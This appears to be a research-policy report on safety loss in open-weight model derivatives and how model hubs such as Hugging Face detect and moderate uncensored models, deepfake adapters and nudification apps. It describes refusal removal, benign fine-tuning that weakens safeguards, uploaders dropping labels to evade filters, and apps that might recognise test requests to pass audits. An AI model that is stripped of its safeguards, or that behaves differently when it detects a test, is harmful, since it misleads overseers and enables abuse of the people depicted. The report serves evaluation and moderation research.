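In the invented safety card, Larkfield-8B-Tutor's compliance rate rose from 3% to 11% after training on homework exercises, though nobody would label the model "uncensored". Researchers have found similar losses of safety in real models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on three harmless datasets, which covered school mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

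Training on as few as 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues used a calculation on the model to select 100 examples that would have this effect. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after training on these examples, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones. The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

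A person reading that data would have found nothing to object to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that tools for detecting toxic text can miss such examples entirely. Reddy and colleagues applied their own calculation to a public training set of 939,343 examples and removed the 20% that seemed most likely to weaken safeguards. Models trained on the rest resisted one type of attack better, with success rates up to 22% lower. Removing examples that a language model judged unsafe based on their text worked less well. A model card can therefore describe the training data completely and honestly without warning that the model's safeguards may be weaker.

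Those experiments used models that researchers had trained themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They gathered 2,688 derivatives of four small base models, filtered their model cards by keyword, and had a language model read the rest. Only 147 derivatives documented any safety intentions or measures. They then hand-picked well-documented derivatives with a range of purposes and compared each with the official instruction-following version of its base model.

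The safety score below is the average of a model's results on five test sets. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model complied with fewer harmful requests.

| Purpose of the derivative | Base model | Safety note on the card? | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | +18.5 |
| Step-by-step instruction following | Llama-3.2-1B | No | +6.2 |
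| Checking other models' output | Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | +0.5 |
| Generating calls to other software | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | −1.1 |
| Removing refusals | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes, describing the removal | −1.9 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | −2.0 |
| Following instructions, trained on harmful data | Qwen3-1.7B | No | −2.7 |
| Writing code | Llama-3.2-1B | No | −3.1 |
| Calling functions | Llama-3.2-1B | No | −5.7 |
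| Competitive programming | Qwen3-1.7B | No | −13.5 |
| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | −14.2 |

The model trained on content-safety data lost the most points, and the programming model lost far more than the one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. On average, the six derivatives with a safety note barely changed, and the five without one lost 3.7 points. With so few models, and changes ranging from +18.5 to −14.2 among those with a note, that difference could easily be due to chance. Han and Takahashi call the notes "a poor prior", meaning that they are little help in predicting how a model will behave before anyone tests it.

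The small loss after refusal removal is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's results. The test conditions probably explain part of the discrepancy, because Han and Takahashi gave every model the same opening instructions, which included a command to refuse unsafe requests. They also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. At least half of each group had deliberately weakened safeguards or harmful training data, but the average safety score rose by 1.4 points in one group and fell by only 2.3 in the other. Someone running a derivative at home can leave out the command to refuse, so a hub that tested models only with the command might approve some that would behave much worse without it.

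Noise in the scoring is another possible explanation. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on a single judge could even reverse the estimated effect of a safety patch the researchers tried on these models, so they treat the size of each change as a rough indication.

Han and Takahashi also measured how similar each derivative's internal pattern for refusing was to its base model's. Across 12 small models, lower similarity was only weakly associated with a larger overall loss in performance (a correlation of about −0.23), so the measure couldn't replace running the model.

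### Why a safety score needs a measure of capability

The tool-using model gained 18.5 points on safety, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. It refused more requests in general, which makes the safety gain much less impressive.

A broken model can also be wrongly judged unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. They varied the training settings and tested each model on 1,840 unsafe requests after every pass through the data. Some models were trained on multiple-choice questions and learned to reply with a single letter, even to unsafe requests. Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

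Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the apparent damage depended on when they measured it. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes and then recovered. After five passes, only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and one of the Qwen models had improved. Conclusions about the same models also depended on whether the judge checked for harmful content or for compliance.

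The evidence still shows that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but general estimates of the loss are unreliable because the result depends on the base model, the length of training, and the judge. A hub could not tell whether Tutor had become less safe just by knowing that the schoolteacher trained it on homework exercises.

Broken models have little effect on Sokhansanj's main result, since nonsense counted as non-compliance and made up only 2.6% of the modified models' responses. But counting nonsense this way can make a broken model look safe. Reporting refusals, coherent harmful answers and nonsense separately would keep readers from mistaking a broken model for a safe or an unsafe one.

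### Compliance and dangerous capability

A model may comply with a dangerous request but give useless advice. Its compliance rate measures only how often it complies, while the harm someone could do with it also depends on what information it can provide.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) combines the two. For biological risks, it multiplies a model's accuracy on a test of potentially dangerous knowledge, $a$, by its compliance rate on harmful biology requests, $c$. The product is the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the safeguards:

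$$G = a_{\text{after}}c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}c_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose two models each comply with 5% of requests before removal and 90% afterwards, and removal doesn't affect what they know. The smaller model scores 30% on the knowledge test, so its gap is 0.30 × 0.90 − 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.255. The larger model scores 80%, so its gap is 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.68. Both are labeled "uncensored" and have the same compliance rate, but the larger model's gap is more than twice as large.

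*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, where the gap widens as model size increases. Sokhansanj found no relation between size and compliance. A hub that ranked derivatives by compliance alone could therefore spend as much effort on a tiny model as on a far more capable one.

The safety gap is only an estimate of what a model could contribute to harm. The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Most of the smaller model's gap in the example could come from guessing. A high score also doesn't show that the model could guide a person through practical work. Actual harm depends on who uses the model, what they could have found elsewhere, and whether they have the materials and skills needed.

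### What each release detail reveals

Labels have the most direct support as a sign that a derivative is unsafe, but some labels are more useful than others. "Uncensored" and similar words were associated with high compliance in Sokhansanj's tests. The "not-for-all-audiences" tag would miss most uncensored models, because Lin and colleagues found it on only 1,916 of the 11,598 they classed as uncensored (16.5%).

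Han and Takahashi's small sample suggests that the general safety text in a model card is a weak guide to whether a derivative is unsafe. Lin and colleagues built a classifier that uses model cards, and it misclassified Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored. They attribute such errors to disclaimers about unpredictable output.

A declared training dataset is more useful for identifying an unsafe model when the dataset is openly harmful. One model's page in Lin and colleagues' study didn't mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain toxic material, and the model answered 51 of 55 harmful requests. A harmless dataset is much less informative, since training even on mathematics questions can weaken a model's refusals.

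The link between a model's licence and its behaviour is mostly a guess. A developer who restricts uses might also train models more carefully, but the few test results in the section on licences suggested the opposite. Lin and colleagues found that website operators used at least 25.5% of the open models behind uncensored AI services in ways that broke the models' licences. This is evidence of how people treat licences, but it doesn't show whether models under one licence refuse more often than models under another.

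A declared parent with weakened safeguards is a good reason to suspect the derivative, especially if the derivative is only a compressed copy. A parent with strong safeguards is much weaker evidence that the derivative is safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation applies only to the exact model tested and that derivatives drift further from that model with each generation. The first claim follows from the fine-tuning experiments. The second is plausible, but none of the tests described above tracked a family of models over several generations.

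Sokhansanj's results also suggest that a base model's tendency to refuse requests may not survive deliberate attempts to remove it. Unmodified Qwen models refused more requests than unmodified Llama models, yet some Qwen derivatives were among the most compliant and Llama derivatives were among the least. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a research team bypassed the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models it tested. So a derivative's base model is not currently a good reason to exempt it from checks. The base model is more useful for estimating capability, because a derivative usually keeps most of its base model's knowledge.

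An uploader's record is a promising signal, although the tests above didn't measure how well it predicts compliance. In the 10a Labs survey, 22 accounts published 31% of the originals, which suggests that someone who has uploaded many safety-removed models will upload more. But each of the 1,055 producers had a first upload, so at least 30% of the 3,471 originals came from accounts that hadn't published such a model before.

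Gating could be a sign of either a safe or an unsafe model. Cautious developers gate safe models, but someone who releases a model with its safeguards removed may also gate it to limit who gets it. An ungated page may also host an unchanged copy of a gated model. None of the tests above compared gated and ungated derivatives, so they give hubs no evidence that either setting is a sign of safety.

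### Finding unlabelled models through their relations

Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models whose pages did not describe them as uncensored. Their method, UFinder, combines the text on each page with information about related models and datasets.

1. They collected 17,104 language models by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and 41 names of popular models, and by adding models from a directory and from suspicious websites. They also collected 1,309 related datasets.
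2. They joined these into a network, with an arrow from each parent to its derivative and from each dataset to any model trained on it.
3. Software converted each page's description and list of parents into 4,096 numbers.
4. A neural network updated each item's numbers using those of its neighbours. It computed

$$h'_v = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu} W h_u$$

Here $h_u$ is the list of numbers for a neighbour $u$, $W$ is a set of learned weights, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is how much that neighbour counts when the network classifies item $v$.

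5. The network learned from examples that people had already classified, then classified the rest.

If the hobbyist in the Larkfield story had named both parents of the merge, UFinder could have linked it to the story-writing model and flagged it as suspect, even without a label. It would then have flagged the redistributor's compressed copy too. But the hobbyist named only Tutor, the homework helper, so UFinder would have linked the merge only to that model.

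The researchers tested the method on 2,436 models, half uncensored and half safety-trained. It classified 98.9% of them correctly, compared with 85.4% for a language model that read the pages and 74.2% for keyword matching. A simpler method that spread known labels along the links reached 87.0%, which suggests that relations carry useful information. But the researchers' ablation tests (which remove or replace parts of a method) kept the text, so they don't measure how much the relations would add to a classifier trained on the same text alone.

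The 98.9% probably overstates how well UFinder would find models with uninformative pages. At least 866 of the 1,218 uncensored examples had the tag "uncensored", and the researchers used descriptions to confirm the rest. The safety-trained examples came from companies and other official organisations. The classifier could have done well partly by distinguishing official cards from hobbyists' cards, which wouldn't help it classify models that all came from hobbyists.

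Lin and colleagues also tested behaviour by putting 55 harmful requests to 84 models that UFinder had classed as uncensored and 22 that it had classed as safety-trained. The uncensored group gave no recognisable refusal to 69.3% of requests, compared with 23.1% for the other group. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the uncensored group's answers at 4.24 and the other group's at 1.94. This is good evidence that the two classes differ in behaviour as well as in their descriptions. However, the uncensored class includes base models that never had safety training, so a model in that class has not necessarily had safeguards removed.

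### A filter before and after uploaders change their labels

In this invented example, a hub has 10,000 derivatives, of which 500 are unsafe. The hub flags every model whose name or tags include words such as "uncensored". This filter catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The filter flags 400 unsafe models and 95 harmless ones, so 400 of its 495 flags are right. In general, if a share $p$ of models are unsafe, and the filter catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged model is unsafe is

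$$P(U \mid T) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.81$$

Suppose the hub starts removing flagged models, and many uploaders respond by deleting the words that triggered the flag while leaving the weights unchanged. The filter would then catch only 20% of the unsafe models.

| | Before uploaders drop the labels | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models flagged | 400 | 100 |
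| Harmless models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 51% |
| Unsafe models missed | 100 | 400 |
| Share of unflagged models that are unsafe | 1.1% | 4.1% |

After the change, a flag is still evidence that a model is unsafe, because about half of the flagged models are unsafe compared with 5% of all models. But a model without a flag is almost as likely to be unsafe as one chosen at random, so a moderator who assumed that unflagged models were safe would miss most of the unsafe ones.

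The result depends heavily on the share of harmless models that the filter flags. Judging by Lin and colleagues' figures, keyword matching caught nearly all of the uncensored examples but also flagged about half of the safety-trained ones. Their search covered the text of the cards, and long official cards may use the same terms when they discuss risks. If the hub's filter wrongly flagged 50% of harmless models instead of 1%, only 400 of its 5,150 flags would be right, or about 8%. Searching only names and tags would probably reduce the number of false flags.

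The share of unsafe models matters too. If only 50 of the 10,000 were unsafe, the original filter would find 40 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. A filter that works well on a group of suspicious models can therefore produce mostly false alarms when a hub applies it to every upload.

Accidental loss of safeguards limits what honest labelling can achieve. If 200 of the 500 unsafe models had lost their safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, their makers wouldn't know to label them. Even if every other uploader labelled their models honestly, the filter would catch at most 300, or 60%.

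### Why labels may change under enforcement

People search for "uncensored", so uploaders who dropped the word to avoid removal would need another way to attract users. Some would probably switch to code words that their regular users understand. Others could leave the page blank and bring in users through outside links. Makers of tools that undress people in images already publish some of them without labels, as the next section describes.

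A model's relations to other models would be harder to hide than a tag, but only if uploaders declare them. An uploader who removes the tag can also leave the parent and dataset fields empty. Lin and colleagues report that UFinder makes errors when a page has neither a useful description nor links to other items. A hub could identify some undeclared parent models by comparing weights, although small edits and merges make that difficult.

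Uploaders would probably abandon the label faster if hubs automatically banned models that carry it than if hubs only used it to select models for private testing, because a ban gives them more reason to change their wording. The tests in this section all took place at one point in time, so they can't show how uploaders would respond.

### Problems with the samples

Sokhansanj, 10a Labs, and Lin and colleagues all relied heavily on keyword searches. These searches can find many models with a given label, and testing those models can show how often the label is right. But unsafe models without a label may never enter the sample, so this method can't show how many there are. Lin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also searching for popular model names, but those searches returned 1,566 models, compared with 15,732 from keywords.

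Han and Takahashi's sample has a different bias, towards well-documented derivatives, so their results may not apply to the many derivatives with short or automatically generated model cards. They also included models with deliberately weakened safeguards, so their average would be a misleading estimate of the accidental loss of safeguards across a hub.

Even with a large random sample, comparing gated and ungated derivatives could mislead if the comparison didn't account for the base model. Suppose 2% of the derivatives of one base model are unsafe, compared with 10% for another, and gating makes no difference within either family. If 80% of gated derivatives come from the first family and 80% of ungated ones from the second, then 3.6% of gated derivatives and 8.4% of ungated ones are unsafe. Gating would seem to cut the risk by more than half, even though the whole difference came from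 the base models.

In Han and Takahashi's data, differences between base models appear large enough to matter. One uploader trained derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful dataset. The average score across safety, cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability fell by 6.1 points for the Qwen derivative and 17.5 for the Llama one. Because the comparison includes only one derivative of each base model, differences in training could also have contributed.

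Uploaders cause a similar problem because they tend to reuse tags, licences, card templates and methods. One account in Sokhansanj's collection hosted 18.5% of the repositories. If a researcher tested 100 models from such an account and found that they all complied, the researcher would still know little about models that other people upload with the same tag. A filter that seemed accurate could therefore fail when a new uploader with different habits became popular.

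### How to test release details properly

A better study would sample text-generating models at random from a hub's full list, rather than only from declared derivatives, because most model records on Hugging Face have no valid declared parent. Researchers would then compare weights to find undeclared derivatives, and load any adapter with its base model.

Researchers would save each model's label, card, licence, declared parent, uploader and access settings on the day they sample it, since uploaders can change them later. A separate team would then test the models without seeing any of this information. Researchers would also need to replace the file names, because many contain words such as "uncensored". Judges would see only the requests and the answers.

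The tests would include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks. Each derivative and its parent would answer them both with and without an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Comparing their answers would show whether a missing safeguard was lost in modification or was never in the parent. People would need to check a random sample of the automated judgements, paying particular attention to incoherent answers.

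If 5% of derivatives were unsafe, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 unsafe ones. If 80 of those had a label, the margin of error on that 80% would be about eight percentage points either way, which is accurate enough for planning. At Lin and colleagues' rate of ten minutes per model, one machine would take about two weeks to install them all, before any tests. The researchers would need to sample extra models with rare settings, such as manual approval before download, and then weight the results so that those models didn't count too heavily.

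To learn how much each release detail helps identify unsafe models, the researchers would compare derivatives of the same base model and treat models from one uploader as a group. They would also test whether a rule based on some accounts still worked on others. Labels might be good for finding models whose safeguards were deliberately removed but useless for finding those that lost them by accident, and an uploader's history might help only with accounts that have uploaded many models.

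Researchers should then repeat the study after the hub starts enforcing a rule about labels. If the share of unsafe models that had a label fell from 80% to 20%, but 5% of all models were still unsafe, the rule would have changed what uploaders wrote without making the hub's models any safer.

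## What do model hubs forbid, and what do they remove?

Hugging Face bans content made for certain purposes, such as breaking into computers, but its listed prohibitions don't mention removing a model's refusals. Its moderators therefore have to decide whether a model modified this way breaks some other rule. An uploader who deletes the word "uncensored" to avoid a ban is reacting either to a hub's rules or to a guess about how the hub applies them.

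### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can look at a photograph that someone has complained about, but what a model produces depends on what somebody asks for. The merged model in the Larkfield story could write a bedtime story for one person and a scam message for another. If a hub deletes the model, both people lose it, whereas a social network can delete a scam message and leave everyone else's messages up.

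Some models are more like posts because their weights in effect store content. For example, an adapter trained on photographs of one actress reproduces her face. A model can therefore hold content and also be an open-ended tool, and a rule written for content works badly for tools. If a hub judged only what a file contains, it would allow nearly every language model with its safeguards removed. But banning every model that someone could misuse would mean deleting ordinary models too, because a chatbot that programs well can write malicious code once a user gets past its refusals.

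### What Hugging Face's policy covers

Hugging Face's content policy applies to models as well as comments, because the company's *Terms of Service* (2022) include code, data, applications and software in "Content". The current policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

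The policy mixes three tests: what an uploader made something for, what it contains, and what someone could do with it.

| Rule | Test | What a moderator needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No content designed to disrupt, damage or break into systems | Purpose | Why the uploader made it |
| No content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code | Content, and possibly capability | Whether the files contain such code, or whether the model writes it |
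| No sexual content made without explicit consent, and none involving minors | Content | Who appears in it, and whether they agreed |
| Before uploading, take steps to reduce the risk that people could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material | Capability | What a user could produce with it |

The wording of the first two rules comes from ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The second rule is hard to apply to a language model. If "generate" covered anything a model might write on request, the rule would ban most models that can program. Hugging Face hosts thousands of those, so it presumably reads the rule more narrowly, but the wording doesn't show how narrowly.

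ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes the rule on sexual content, along with bans on harassment, hate speech, terrorist content and publishing private information. The sexual content rule depends on consent, not on how explicit the material is. This follows from Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which made consent a core value, both in what users see and in how the platform's content represents people. A model that writes erotic fiction about invented adults doesn't break this rule.

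Hugging Face evidently applies its ban on content "created without explicit consent" to adapters as well as images, since it has removed some adapters built to produce such images. The rule could be read more narrowly, as covering only the images people make with an adapter, because the adapter itself contains no pictures.

Of the four, only the duty to reduce risk before uploading clearly concerns capability. It may not apply to everyone, because ConductAtlas labels the clause as applying to Australian users.

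Hugging Face can also moderate content outside the listed categories, which ConductAtlas describes as a case-by-case assessment of new machine-learning risks. Its terms of service go further, letting it remove anything at any time if it has "a concern". The company could therefore take down every safety-removed model without changing its rules.

### Reports, sanctions and appeals

Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page. They choose a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and write a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

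A public report lets the uploader reply and other users add evidence. It's a poor way to complain about a sexual deepfake, because the person depicted would have to draw attention to the model to get it removed. Reports can also be private. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, responded to a private report by telling the owner of an app that the app's gallery contained material that broke the policy. The owner could still edit the app while it was flagged. The employee asked the owner to add guardrails or remove the material, and offered to reinstate the page after these changes.

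Asking an owner for changes is one of the milder sanctions. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, staff can also unrank content, add the "not-for-all-audiences" tag, disable access, restrict a user's interactions, or suspend or close an account. The policy gives no criteria for choosing among these. Asking for changes makes sense for an app, since its owner can add a filter, but much less sense for a safety-removed model, whose owner would have to restore the refusals and so defeat the purpose of publishing it.

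An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company. If that fails, the policy recognises their right under the EU's Digital Services Act to go to a certified dispute settlement body, as ConductAtlas notes.

Removing a model from the hub doesn't delete other people's copies, and the terms of service protect some of them. An uploader who makes a repository public grants every other user an irrevocable licence to copy and modify its contents through the hub. When someone closes an account, Hugging Face tries to delete that person's repositories within 90 days but leaves copies made by others. These provisions stop uploaders from breaking other people's projects by changing their minds. Hugging Face would have to find the copies before it could remove them under its own rules.

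### How GitHub treats similar projects

GitHub faces some of the same decisions because it hosts many projects that download or modify models. Its rule on sexual deepfakes is broader than Hugging Face's. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans any project built to make sexual images of people with AI without their consent, and any project that promotes or hints at that use. Moderators consider the project in context, including how its maker configured and marketed it. The rule plainly covers tools, so an adapter doesn't have to count as an image to fall under it.

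GitHub is more permissive about cybersecurity. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows dual-use content, which can help both attackers and defenders, because GitHub believes this content has educational value and benefits security researchers overall. GitHub assumes that people who publish it mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular item to disrupt an ongoing attack.

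The two companies could therefore treat the same cyber project differently. Hugging Face's rule depends on what the maker designed the project to do, while GitHub mostly waits for evidence that people are abusing it. GitHub's approach suits code that a researcher publishes to demonstrate a flaw, because software makers can then fix it. The approach suits a safety-removed model less well, because such a model can help with many attacks, and people who run it on their own computers leave no public evidence of abuse.

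### Deepfake adapters of named people

Adapters that reproduce a real person's face should be among the easiest for hubs to identify, since the file name often includes the person's name and the adapter's purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake models listed on Hugging Face and Civitai, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% targeted women, including both global celebrities and Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

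These figures come from listings, so they don't show how many images people made, or how many of those were sexual. But many uploaders signaled that they intended the models for making nonconsensual intimate images.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to archive them, and they copied more than 5,000 from Civitai to Hugging Face.

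The ban made these models harder to find on Civitai, but the advance notice gave users time to copy them, and Hugging Face had to deal with models that Civitai had decided to stop hosting. The 5,000 archived models are about a seventh of the number in *Deepfakes on Demand*, although the archivers may have saved others elsewhere and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of model.

In July 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes. The company removed some but not all of them, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A cautious reading of the policy doesn't easily explain why the others stayed up, because Hugging Face had the links and the models' purpose was clear.

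When Transformer looked again in June 2026, one Hugging Face user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress, a leading judge and a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. The file names showed that the adapters were meant for a base model used mainly for pornography. None of the adapters had an age gate. The site also still hosted many adapters of well-known entertainers, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

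Most of the users from the previous year's investigation still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face or the users themselves had taken down some or all of their content. Users who keep their accounts can publish again, but Transformer doesn't report how often they did, so its findings are better evidence that removal was incomplete than that users reoffended. Hugging Face didn't answer Transformer's request for comment before publication.

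Hugging Face could probably have found many of these adapters without running them, by searching file names for well-known people and the pornographic base model. So the difficulty of judging a model can't explain why they stayed up. Hugging Face may have too few moderators, rely on reports, or give these cases low priority, but the public record doesn't show which.

### A cyber model removed in October 2026

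The cyber case is harder because the model's purpose is less clear. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model, with its safeguards removed. Its uploader had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had several models on the site under labels such as "unrestricted". One was another version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

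Judging from these two pages alone, the rule seems to depend on how a model is advertised. The deleted page advertised attacks, while the one that stayed up advertised a lack of restrictions, so only the deleted page clearly met the test of being "designed to" break into systems. The two models might still behave almost identically. An uploader could conclude from this that the same weights would be allowed under a different title.

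Other cases don't fit that explanation. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders whose pages still advertised offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). If that's true, the model seems to break the rule on malicious code as well as the rule about a model's purpose. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

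Perhaps someone reported the first model and nobody reported the rest. Moderators may also have accepted that "offensive" has an innocent meaning in this field, where companies pay testers to attack their systems to find weaknesses. Only one removal is known, and no reason was given for it, so uploaders can't tell what the rule is and researchers can't predict which models will stay online.

How dangerous an upload is depends on its base model as well as its label. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Known vulnerabilities often have fixes already, so these exploits mostly threaten people who haven't updated their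 browsers. Even so, a small model with the same words on its page would be much less dangerous, and Hugging Face's rule about purpose doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The dispute over safety-removed models

Hugging Face has described its general approach but not a rule for these models. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company accepts that hosting can amplify harm and says it analyses "the tensions in play for each context". Its 2023 policy announcement adds that staff prefer users and repository owners to settle conflicts together, and that staff intervene only when necessary. That may work for a disputed model card, but it's less useful when the owner and the users all want a model without refusals and the person at risk is someone else.

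People who want the models to stay online point out that a model can lack refusals without anyone planning to use it for a crime. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that removing them turns a model into "an answering machine". Lin and colleagues' study gives this argument some support, since far more uploaders advertised adult role-play than offensive cybersecurity. Researchers also have uses for such models. The Apertus developers gave outside evaluators versions without refusals, and security testers may need a model that will discuss attacks in detail.

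Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries about giving everyone finished models without restriction. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries more about capability. He thinks open models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, and that anyone can get them without guardrails.

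Much of the disagreement is about how many people would give up if they couldn't find a finished model. Deleting a model from a hub does little to hinder a criminal who can remove refusals, but it might greatly hinder someone with no technical skill, at least until they find a copy elsewhere. The automated tool that appeared in November 2025 narrows Woodward's gap by reducing the expertise needed. Nobody has measured how many people still can't remove refusals themselves.

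Some people need models without refusals for research, but that does not mean every such model must be available to anonymous users. But a ban on all of them would affect many people with lawful purposes. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could control its refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

### Apps that run on the hub

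Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are apps that let people use a model in a web browser without downloading anything. Spaces run on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so requests and results pass through its systems, and it can switch off a Space at any time. It loses this control over weights once people download them.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports a three-part study of image apps on the site, done for AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms.

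They first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. About 3% checked their output, usually with a standard filter for explicit images, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

The 3% figure is based on the apps' own code. Not all of the other 97% could undress someone, since many image apps can't edit photographs of people. An app that sends requests to an outside service might also be covered by a filter that isn't in its own code.

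In the second part, the researchers tested nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, generated with AI so that no real person was involved, and asked for an undressed version in one short, plain sentence. Seven of the nine complied. Because the sample is small, the true share among similar models could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. But Hugging Face ranked these editors highest, so a visitor was likely to see them first.

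For the third part, the researchers set up decoy image-editing Spaces and recorded what people submitted over a week. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of an image, and the researchers didn't record accounts or IP addresses. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
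|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Sexual requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests of that kind in which the person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests that involved a recognisable person | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

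The last row matters for moderation because a hub can look for famous names. The adapters that Transformer found targeted famous people, but nearly all the people in the decoy requests were unknown, so a list of celebrities would have missed them. Some of the pictures may have been AI-generated, and the researchers couldn't tell how many showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. They counted submissions, not people, and users with sexual requests may have reworded them and tried again after an error message more often than users who wanted to remove a background. That would make the share of users with sexual requests lower than 73%. A vision-language model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand but didn't publish its accuracy. The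 figures are still strong evidence that this use is common on such apps, since even a sizeable error would leave hundreds of sexual requests in one week.

The researchers also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by quality and price. Moderators can read these posts as they would on any other site, so the difficulty of judging models doesn't justify leaving the posts up.

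### Could Hugging Face filter its apps?

Two days after the study came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cites the company's response as reported by WIRED. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on it. It also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, how many apps it had removed, and how a person depicted in such an image could notify it.

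The company's position reflects a real technical difficulty. Each Space runs code written by its author, and authors can handle text and pictures in different ways, so a single filter might not recognise all of them.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, instead propose testing each app from outside. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) Of the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces, about 46 (83%) used Gradio, a common framework that lets other software send requests automatically. A hub could send each of these apps a test picture, ask for an undressed version and examine the result.

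The test has to check both whether the result is explicit, using software that detects sexual content, and whether it still shows the person in the original picture, using face-matching software. An explicit result that shows somebody else doesn't count, because adults can lawfully use AI to make sexual images. The face check needs a cut-off for how similar two faces must be. A strict cut-off misses images in which the face has changed slightly, while a loose one flags images of different people who look alike.

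The test could miss degrading changes that leave the person clothed, which some users asked for, because ordinary nudity detection may not flag them. It also misses apps that generate a celebrity from a name, since there is no picture to compare. An app's owner could change the code after the app passes, or try to make the app recognise the test and refuse only the test's requests.

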